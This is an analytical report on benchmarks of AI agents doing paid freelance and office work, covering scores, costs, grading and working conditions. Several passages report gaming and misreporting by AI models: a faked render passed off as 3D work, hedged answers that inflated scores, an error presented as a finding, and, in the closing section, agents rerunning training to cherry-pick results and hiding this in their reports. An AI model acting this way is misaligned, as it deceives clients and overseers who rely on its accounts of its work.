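Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money. Its six successes were worth $287 on average, less than half the average for the whole set. The other agents show the same pattern. However, their successes weren't unusually cheap compared with the median project, which was worth $200. Because a few expensive projects account for so much of the money, an agent that succeeded on six projects at random would also usually earn less than 2.5% of the money. The agents completed some ordinary small jobs and none of the big ones, but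 there were too few successes to tell whether price affected which projects they completed.

Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*, a summary of the paper, puts autoflation at about 4% by that time. The agents' earnings, including those from a second version of GPT-5, add up to only 4.6% of the total, so this figure can be right only if the agents succeeded mostly on different projects. If it is right, a buyer who could pick the right agent for each job would have saved more than three times as much as by using Manus alone.

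### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Progress was slow at first, and in February 2026 Brand and Burnham reported that the best score was still about 4%. A large increase came in July, when the benchmark's developers published results for three newer models in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The rates below are from the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

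| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.50% |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Scale Labs gives no margins of error, but the number of projects allows a rough estimate. Fable 5's score corresponds to about 38 successes in 240. If the projects are a random sample of similar work, the true rate probably lies between 12% and 21%. The same calculation for Manus in 2025 gives 1% to 5%, so chance cannot explain the rise. Chance could explain smaller gaps, such as Opus 4.8's five-project lead over GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6's one-project lead over Opus 4.5.

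Several reports from July, including Clark's in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. An extract on the website Human Progress shows that the Center for AI Safety's announcement originally gave that score too. The difference seems to come from an unfinished evaluation. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Both percentages fit 35 successes, which would be 16.1% of 218 projects, or 14.6% of 240 if the 22 missing projects are counted as failures. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), adds that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, so the interim score was probably not far off.

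A final score of 15.8% would fit 38 successes in 240, which would mean three more successes among the missing 22. This is a guess, because the Center for AI Safety didn't explain the change in its announcement. The center repeated the 15.8% figure on 29 July, in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026).

No later results seem to have come out by early December 2026, and the developers haven't published dollars earned for any of the three models from July. Stronger models have appeared since, so 15.8% may well understate what the best agents can now do. The closest evidence comes from different tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both of those newer models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

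### Better models or better working conditions

The agents of July 2026 had much better working conditions than those of 2025, so the scores compare more than the models.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | 1 hour by default in the computer-use scaffold | Up to 24 hours |
| Budget per project | At most $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Little relevant software preinstalled | More than 30 professional applications |
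| Hardware | No dedicated GPU mentioned | An Nvidia A100 GPU when a task needs it |
| Checking | Mostly left to the agent | A second agent reviews the work |

Brand and Burnham argued that the early evaluations probably didn't show the models at their best. They pointed to the one-hour limit, the missing software, and tools poorly suited to the work. One scaffold strongly encouraged agents to make videos with Google's Veo 3, so their videos were subject to that model's weaknesses, such as garbled text. Money was probably less of a constraint than time, since an average attempt cost only $2.34.

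The benchmark's developers told Brand and Burnham that they had since installed more software and greatly extended the time limit. The developers tested Opus 4.5 after making these changes, and it scored 3.75%. More time and software therefore didn't greatly improve the results of late-2025 models.

For the July tests, the developers switched to the model makers' own coding agents, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's. They added a tool that lets the agent operate graphical programs by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot to see the result. They also introduced what they call a worker-critic loop, in which one agent does the work and another opens the files and checks them against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic is satisfied or the spending limit is reached. The developers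 found this helpful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

The developers didn't publish scores for older models under the new conditions. The model, the scaffold and the checking all changed between the Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 runs, so the published results can't show how much each contributed to the rise from 4.17% to 8.33%. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high. It had three times the budget, but its tokens also cost more, and the developers had set both budgets so that most projects would finish without reaching the limit. The model therefore probably accounts for most of the difference.

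An operator has little reason to care whether an improvement comes from the model or the scaffold, because they can use the same coding agents and add a critic too. The critic is also a fair substitute in a test of unsupervised work, because it involves no human. But the operator has to pay for the extra hours, the GPU and the second agent on each attempt, whether or not the client accepts the result.

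The agents may still have been at a disadvantage after the July upgrade, because their virtual computers run Linux, which lacks Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360. Brand and Burnham had also complained that the agents have to use free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD.

### An automated judge that was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the developers tried to replace it with an agent. This automated judge opened both deliverables in the appropriate applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The developers adjusted its strictness on four earlier agents until its overall pass rate roughly matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then used it on two other models.

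| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's deliverables as people did, and more than twice as many of Opus 4.8's. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a benchmark that relied on it could identify the better of two agents but would badly overstate how much of its work either could sell. OpenAI found a milder version of this problem with the automated grader for GDPval.

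The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging these projects takes the same skills as doing them, and agents are still weak at operating professional software. In one of its examples, a client supplied a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements of an apartment, and wanted a clean plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, along with the 3D model behind them. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator would have had to open the model to see that the picture didn't come from it. GPT-5.5 had worked with a critic, which either missed the fake or ran out of budget before getting it fixed.

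The automated judge's mistakes also suggest that an agent would have trouble deciding whether its own work is ready to send. If GPT-5.5 submitted only the deliverables this judge approved, people would accept at most 35% of them (6.25/17.9), and that assumes the judge approved every good one. For Opus 4.8, the limit is 44%. These rates are far better than the 6% and 8% accepted without filtering, so filtering could spare an agent many rejections and bad reviews. But more than half of what it sent would still be unacceptable, and the judge could compare each deliverable with a professional's finished version, which a working agent would not have.

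### Long projects were not harder

Forecasts of AI progress often use a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. This approach assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tested this assumption by grouping RLI projects by how many hours each took the professional. The AI success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the hours increased.

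The organisation's explanation is that hours measure only one kind of difficulty. A skilled person may be able to transcribe music or test a real-time game quickly, but current agents still can't do either. Digital art and code that take a person hours can take an agent minutes. The finding is provisional because GPT-5.5 had only about 15 successes and Opus 4.8 about 20. When these are divided among several groups, one or two projects can change the shape of the line. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of work, more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and found that AI was improving broadly across them, with little sign of abrupt jumps on narrow groups of tasks.

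If the RLI finding holds, nobody can estimate an agent's freelance income by checking which jobs are shorter than its time horizon. An agent choosing its own work also couldn't rely on bidding for the quickest jobs.

The finding also affects how much money Fable 5's score might represent. Longer projects generally paid more, so if length doesn't affect the agent's success, it should have completed some of the expensive ones. If its success is unrelated to price, the 15.8% of projects it completed would be worth about $22,800 of the $143,991 total. If its 38 successes instead paid as little on average as Manus's did in 2025, they would be worth about $10,900. The actual figure could fall outside this range, because the $22,500 project alone is worth about as much as the higher estimate.

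## Comparing office work with an expert's: GDPval

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers the documents, spreadsheets and presentations produced in office jobs. Experts compare a model's work with that of a professional in the same occupation, without knowing which is which. By February 2026, the best model matched or beat the professional in 74% of comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed only about 4% of projects.

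### Thirty tasks from each of 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, such as healthcare, finance and government. From each sector, it selects the occupations with the highest total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer. GPT-4o labelled every task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if its digital share was at least 60%. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses, concierges and private detectives, earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

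Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote GDPval's tasks, drawing on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. On average, five reviewers checked each task. There are 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI released five per occupation, and the published scores come from these 220 tasks.

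Because every occupation has the same number of tasks, order clerks count as much as lawyers in the overall score. A score of 74% therefore doesn't mean a model can do 74% of the work in these occupations, whether measured by hours or by pay. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on talking to people, on personal data or on a company's proprietary software.

### Dollar values without a buyer

To value a task, the researchers multiplied the hours it takes a professional by the occupation's median hourly wage. In their cost analysis, the average public task takes 404 minutes (6.7 hours) and is worth $361, or about $54 an hour. An appendix table gives higher averages for the public tasks, 9.5 hours and $398, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The median value in that table is $175, because a few long tasks pull up the average.

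These amounts are estimates, not actual payments. The task writers estimated the hours, and other experts checked them. The wages are what employees earn, which may differ a lot from what a client would pay for a single piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues think the values are probably too low, because their experts were more experienced than the typical worker. But the values could easily be too high for an agent that sells its work online. The projects in the Remote Labor Index paid about $22 an hour, and at that rate the average GDPval task would bring in about $150.

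### A task from a golf club

The poster *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2026) shows one task in full. A private golf club in Hawaii lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The task is to make a PDF that explains to the club's concierges how to book these stays. One reference file lists the steps and another contains screenshots. The PDF has to include all the steps and tools, use the screenshots as a guide, look professionally branded, and work in print and on screen.

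An expert in the occupation then reads the request and the reference files, and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, giving written reasons. This takes more than an hour on average. Epoch AI describes the three possible results for the model:

- Win: the expert prefers the model's deliverable.
- Tie: the expert rates the two as equally good.
- Loss: the expert prefers the human's deliverable.

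The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. For the 2025 scores, each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

The experts could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but didn't edit the content. An expert with strong feelings about AI could have ranked a model's work too high or too low because of them.

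The task also shows why work given a dollar value based on wages may have no market. A golf club employs a concierge for the whole job and may never consider buying one set of instructions from a stranger. An agent could sell that work only if somebody posted it as a job.

### From 47.6% to 84.9%

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate in the original paper, at 47.6%. Results varied widely by sector, and in government, retail and wholesale trade the strongest models nearly matched the experts. Brand and Burnham give the scores for February 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives those for April.

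| Reported | Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2, highest reasoning effort | 71% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

A model that wins or ties 50% of its comparisons with experts is still worse than they are. If a model and an expert were equally good and tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win 40%, so the model's win-or-tie rate would be 60%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore still behind the experts in 2025, but the models of 2026 are clearly ahead of them on these tasks.

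Small differences between models mean little. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%. The gap is ten points if only wins count, but three if ties count too. GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much per token as GPT-5.5 but scored slightly lower, at 82.3%.

The April figures seem to be the newest official ones. In July, OpenAI reported only scores from another company's version of the test. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, don't include GDPval.

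### GDPval-AA and its Elo ratings

GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, replaces the human experts with AI judges, which are much cheaper. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every model attempts the 220 public tasks in the same scaffold, with up to 250 turns per task. A turn is one reply from the model, including any tool use. A judge then compares two models' deliverables for the same task and picks the better one. Three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, share the judging. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, which the Remote Labor Index also uses.

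These comparisons don't include the professionals' deliverables, so the ratings only show how models compare with each other. The current version fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, but that number is arbitrary, because adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged.

An earlier version did have a human reference point. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis set its June 2026 scale so that the human experts' deliverables rated about 1,000, which suggests that any model with a higher rating beats the experts. But the ratings fit poorly with human graders' judgments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 962, so judges should prefer the human's work slightly more often than not. Human experts had rated Gemini's work as good as or better than the professional's 67.3% of the time. Differences in scaffolds might account for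 some of this gap. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick objected both to the AI judges and to the unclear basis of the human rating.

AI judges may also reward things that clients wouldn't pay for. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it did better on the company's overall index. Astra used 24 turns per task and Sol used 45. The extra turns may have improved Sol's work, or the AI judges may have given higher scores to longer, more elaborate files. Comparisons with human graders could settle this, but GDPval-AA doesn't include any.

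### What a model costs when a person checks its work

When OpenAI released GDPval, it reported that models completed the tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. The Decoder pointed out that these figures include only the model's working time and the price of its tokens. Somebody still has to check the deliverable and redo it if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much of the savings remains after this checking and redoing.

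They write H for the cost of an expert doing the task, which averages $361. R is the cost of an expert reviewing the model's deliverable, which takes 109 minutes and costs $86. M is the cost of running the model. The paper reports that GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than an expert before any review, so M is about $0.76. If the person tries the model once and does the whole task themselves when the result is inadequate, then:

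Expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here w is the model's win rate, the share of its deliverables that graders rated better than the human's. For GPT-5, w is 39%, and the expected cost is:

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

Using GPT-5 saves an average of $54 per task, or 15%, which makes it 1.18 times cheaper than an unaided expert. It would be 474 times cheaper if the model's own cost were the only one counted. That cost is 76 cents per task, so making the model free would add little to the saving. The time saving is smaller, at 11%, because the average task takes 360 minutes instead of 404.

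Using the model is worthwhile only if M + R is less than w × H. At GPT-5's costs, the win rate must be above 24%. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so an expert who tried it first would spend about $402 on the average task, $41 more than working without it.

The person could also ask the model to try again. If they allow up to n attempts, reviewing each one, before doing the task themselves, the formula becomes:

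Expected cost = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

With two attempts, GPT-5's expected cost falls to $274. As n grows, the last term approaches zero and the cost approaches (M + R)/w, or about $222. This limit is the expected cost of a correct answer in *Cost-of-Pass*, with the cost of review added to each attempt. The table shows how many times cheaper or faster each method is than an unaided expert. Values below 1 mean the model makes the work more expensive or slower.

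| Model | Win rate | Model alone: cheaper / faster | One attempt, then repair | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 / 327 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.53 / 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 / 186 | 1.06 / 1.02 | 1.22 / 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 / 161 | 1.13 / 1.08 | 1.47 / 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 / 90 | 1.18 / 1.12 | 1.63 / 1.39 |

The figures for unlimited attempts assume that each attempt has the same chance of success. If GPT-5 fails because it can't read a certain kind of drawing, it will probably fail again, and each further attempt costs another $86 to review.

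Other assumptions make the model look worse than it is. A person who understands why the first attempt failed can write a better prompt, and reviewing gets faster with practice. Repairing a deliverable may also take much less time than starting over. The formula also leaves out the time employers commonly spend reviewing the human's work.

Newer models would save more. If w were 84.9%, GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate, and the other figures stayed the same, the expected cost would be about $141, or 2.6 times less than an expert's. But even if a model won every comparison, each task would still cost $87, about a quarter of an expert's cost, because a person would spend almost two hours checking each deliverable.

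### What changes when nobody checks

An unsupervised agent sends its work to the client without review or repair, so each attempt with GPT-5 costs only $0.76. If the agent could sell its work at GDPval's average value of $361, with no fees and no cost of finding clients, it would break even with an acceptance rate of 0.2%. On these numbers, nearly any agent that could find clients would earn back the cost of its model.

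But the client now has to do the checking. Suppose a client pays a price p only for acceptable work, spends $86 worth of time reviewing it, and hires a human for $361 if it isn't good enough. Trying the agent first is worthwhile for the client only if:

R + w × p + (1 − w) × H < H

Rearranging gives p < H − R/w. With GPT-5's 39% win rate, the client should pay no more than $361 − $86/0.39, or about $140. Removing the human reviewer saves the agent $86 per attempt but lowers the price it can charge by about $220. For GPT-4o, the maximum price is negative, so the client would lose money even if the work were free. At a win rate of 84.9%, the maximum is about $260. Like the paper's formula, this calculation assumes that the human's work needs no review.

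How much the client loses also depends on how bad the failures are. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 deliverables that were judged worse than the human expert's.

| Rating | Share of ratings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | About 3% | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud |
| Bad | About 26% | Unfit for use, such as an incoherent or irrelevant answer |
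| Acceptable but subpar | About 48% | Usable, but the human's was stronger |
| Model better | About 23% | The new expert disagreed with the original verdict |

GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, and 29% of those losses were bad or catastrophic, so at most about 18% of all its deliverables were unusable. An agent's acceptance rate could therefore be far higher than its win rate.

The catastrophic failures are more worrying for an agent without a supervisor. They make up to 1.8% of all deliverables. If each one cost the agent $10,000 (an invented figure) in refunds, damages and lost business, the average loss would be about $180 per job, which is half the price of the job and more than 200 times the cost of running the model. A human reviewer would probably catch many of these failures before the client saw them. Newer models lose less often but may fail just as badly when they do,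 and comparable ratings don't seem to exist for them.

### Briefs, formatting and disagreement between graders

GDPval has the same basic limitation as the other benchmarks, which is that the model gets a complete request and one attempt. The experts rated 89% of the tasks about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

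Scores also depend on how well a model handles file formats. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every type of deliverable except plain text, where GPT-5 led. GPT-5 followed instructions better than the other models, and its losses were mainly due to formatting errors. More than half of its PDFs had black squares. The researchers wrote a prompt telling it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points.

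The early rankings therefore partly reflect how the models were prompted and which tools they had. Claude's results came from its web app with file creation switched on, while OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code. This only slightly weakens the scores as estimates of earning power, because an operator could add the same prompt at almost no cost.

Graders often disagreed about which deliverable was better. The researchers measured agreement by scoring a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0, then subtracting the difference between two graders' scores from 1. Two graders who give the same verdict therefore have 100% agreement, and if only one of them calls a tie, they have 50%. Agreement between human graders averaged 71%. If their disagreements are mostly random, they push every model's score toward the middle, so weak models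 look better than they are and strong models look worse. An agent's clients would be similarly unpredictable, since a report that one manager likes may disappoint another.

OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. But it was less reliable when grading OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it is built on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own output. OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

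Some tasks have become easier with time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the public tasks ask about a period that was in the future when the tasks were written but has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened. Even if every such task changed from a loss to a win, the score would rise by only five points, far less than the 37-point rise between September 2025 and April 2026. It is harder to judge how much developers have trained their models on tasks like these. The requests and reference files have been public since 2025, so the private tasks would make a better test.

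### Why 74% and 4% could both be right

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so the gap between the two benchmarks in February 2026 was not just a result of different models leading each table. The gap remained under the Remote Labor Index's better working conditions of July 2026, where GPT-5.5 scored only 6.25%, compared with 84.9% on GDPval.

The two benchmarks also define success similarly, since both count work that equals the professional's. Brand and Burnham consider the win-or-tie rate the GDPval figure most comparable to the automation rate.

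Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing. Typical tasks are preparing a price quote for medical equipment in Excel or answering an email about a government savings plan. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual and audio work, which models are weaker at. The tasks each benchmark excludes also widened the gap, because the Remote Labor Index leaves out content writing and GDPval leaves out work with proprietary software, which agents might have found difficult.

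Task length could matter too, since the average project in the Remote Labor Index takes 29 hours and the average GDPval task takes seven. In GDPval, models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer, but in the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for agents than shorter ones. If the GDPval pattern still holds, models do worst on the tasks worth the most, and their share of the total dollar value, which OpenAI doesn't publish, would be lower than their win-or-tie rate.

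GDPval is more relevant to an agent that sells reports and spreadsheets made from complete instructions, and the Remote Labor Index to one that sells videos or floor plans. Most prices in the Remote Labor Index are amounts that clients paid a freelancer, while GDPval values its tasks using employees' wages. Agents do far better on GDPval, but it provides less evidence that anyone would buy the work separately.

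## How agents do when the work is untidy and nobody checks it

SWE-Lancer, the Remote Labor Index and GDPval give the agent a complete brief, and someone else decides whether the work is good enough. A worker without a supervisor also has to find the relevant files among everything the client sends, notice when the brief is unclear and ask about it, judge whether the work is good enough to send, and refuse jobs it can't do. Three tests from 2026 cover parts of this. The best scores rose quickly on two, APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam. In the third, Epoch AI held models to the standard it sets for its own employees, and none has met it.

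### Finding two numbers among 166 files

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its authors work at Mercor, which recruits professionals to help train and test AI models. To produce realistic clutter, Mercor had teams of professionals carry out 33 mostly fictional client projects, each over 5 to 10 days. Team members played roles such as partner, analyst and client as they sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides. This left an average of 166 files per project. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete only by using those files.

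One of the shorter tasks asks for a company's price-earnings ratio, using the share price from one file and the earnings per share from another file with a particular date. The calculation is a single division, so the hard part is finding the right two numbers. The files also include duplicates and half-finished work on unrelated projects, though Brand and Burnham can't say how closely this resembles a real office. In a sample of 96 tasks, professionals who hadn't seen them before averaged 1.37 hours per task.

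Each task has between one and ten criteria, about four on average, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. The criteria cover only essential requirements. A language model grades the work, and its verdicts on individual criteria matched human experts' 98.5% of the time. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest pass rate, 24.0%, and GPT-5.2 had 23.0%. The professionals tested their tasks on leading models and made the tasks harder in response, so agents would probably do better on an ordinary sample of the same kind of work.

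### From 30% to 82% on a changed test

Claude Opus 4.6 raised the best score to 30% by February. In September, Mercor replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which has 240 tasks. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, explain that models had been raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. The old judge checked whether the right answer was present and ignored any wrong ones. A client who receives one valuation based on the mean and another based on the median still has to choose between them, which is what they were paying someone else to do. The new judge gives no credit for hedging between several answers, and the instructions warn agents about this.

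Mercor also made the tasks clearer by having experts check that each had a single correct answer and add any missing details to the project's files and messages. It improved the agents' tools too. According to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, each run is now limited to 100 turns and three hours, whereas the first version allowed 250 steps.

Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version at its release with 68.6%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* shows Claude Sonnet 5.5 reaching 75.5% by the end of September, and its *APEX newsletter* shows Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% in October.

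Fable 5.1's scores on both versions give a rough idea of how much the change in the test affected results. On the last leaderboard for the old version, in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, it scored 55.7% in banking and 65.4% in consulting. It wasn't in the top three in law, so it scored at most 66.5% there. Its average was at most about 62.5%, at least six points below its score on version 1.1. Better models probably account for most of the rise since February, but how much is due to the change in the test is uncertain. Hedging had inflated some of the old scores, and Mercor ranked the old leaderboard mainly by a measure that gives partial credit.

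The tools an agent is given also affect its score. Brand and Burnham suspected in February that Mercor's 79 specialised tools were holding the models back, and *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) supports this. On the original 480 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored higher and used fewer tokens with a Unix shell added to the specialised tools than with those tools alone. A shell lets an agent write and run its own programs.

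High scores on APEX-Agents may not carry over to larger collections of files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis with 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks. The information they require is scattered across thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the grading criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

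### Noticing what the brief leaves out

Version 1.1 of APEX-Agents also tests whether an agent looks for information that the brief doesn't contain. For example, a banker's preferred calculation method might appear only in an old email. The agent knows from its instructions that such details may be in the files and messages, but not where to find them.

Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Bennett and colleagues report that searching improved the pass rate on individual tasks by 29.7% for Kimi K3 and 24.3% for Fable 5.1. Some models found the right detail in one run of a task but didn't look for it in another. An operator might get better results by building the search into the scaffold, since a general reminder in the instructions wasn't enough.

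If a real client never wrote the missing detail down, the agent has to ask for it. None of the three tests includes anyone who can answer questions, so their scores don't measure whether an agent would ask at the right moment, or whether it would bother the client with questions it could have answered itself.

Clients can't always tell when an agent's work is incomplete. In one case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work with 50 sets of records, a woman who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed. She would probably have accepted the answer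 and paid for it without knowing that it left out the deadline.

### Projects that took experts days or weeks

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers longer work in a much wider range of fields. It draws on projects that more than 250 professionals had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and about 90% of the tasks are private. They include laying out a circuit board, pricing financial options and outlining structures in brain scans. The agent works on a virtual computer with professional software for up to five hours per task.

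Software does most of the grading by comparing the agent's files with a reference that the agent can't see. Many tasks have a condition that the work must meet to earn any credit. For example, if the agent writes instructions for a machine that cuts metal parts, the software first checks whether the cutting tool would collide with anything. If it would, the score is zero, even if the part would otherwise be accurate. A customer would judge the work in much the same way, since nobody can use instructions that would wreck the machine.

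In the June 2026 paper, the best agent was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex. It completed 24.0% of the 152 public tasks, including 38.1% of the group that current agents find easiest and none of the hardest 38. Sun and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote a quick script because they lacked the specialist knowledge to use the software an expert would have chosen.

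By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, at 45.9%. The new version has 122 public tasks, and its leaderboard has no model in common with the one in the paper, so readers cannot tell from the scores how much of the rise comes from better models and how much from the change of tasks. Kimi 3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, scored 43.4%, three tasks behind the leader. An operator who wanted a model that no company could withdraw would have given up much less performance here than on the coding benchmark FrontierCode.

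### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI used a stricter standard by asking whether it would accept the work from an employee. For its first Epoch Automation Report, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five task areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

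In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would be willing to hand a task over to a model that met 100% of them. Models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. The open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined work.

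In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment to see whether a larger study would be worthwhile. It set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, rather than raising the limit and starting again, as a researcher who noticed the problem would have done.

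Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. The model crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read. Epoch's designer, given the same assignment, made a clean, simple chart.

Epoch removed one task because a model could already do it. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now uses AI for part of this step in its daily work. Leaving the task out means the reported scores slightly understate what the models can do. A model's ability to do this one task also shows how an agent could find paying work before it can do a whole job, if clients buy small pieces of work separately.

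None of the six models that Hong tested in November met the employee standard either, although they included the two highest-ranked on Epoch's index of general AI capability, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and a client paying $50 for a chart may accept work that Epoch would reject. Still, this test is the closest of the three to unsupervised work, because the model had to gather its own context and nobody corrected it along the way.

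### Failed work reported as a success

An unsupervised agent decides when a job is done, so it matters whether it can recognise a failure and whether it will admit to one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents did badly at admitting failure. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. It then compared their results with those of a technique that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen.

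Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after Epoch adjusted for the extra time its method took, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and this made a useless method look better. Both knew this would inflate their results, according to their logs. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing the reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final report, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

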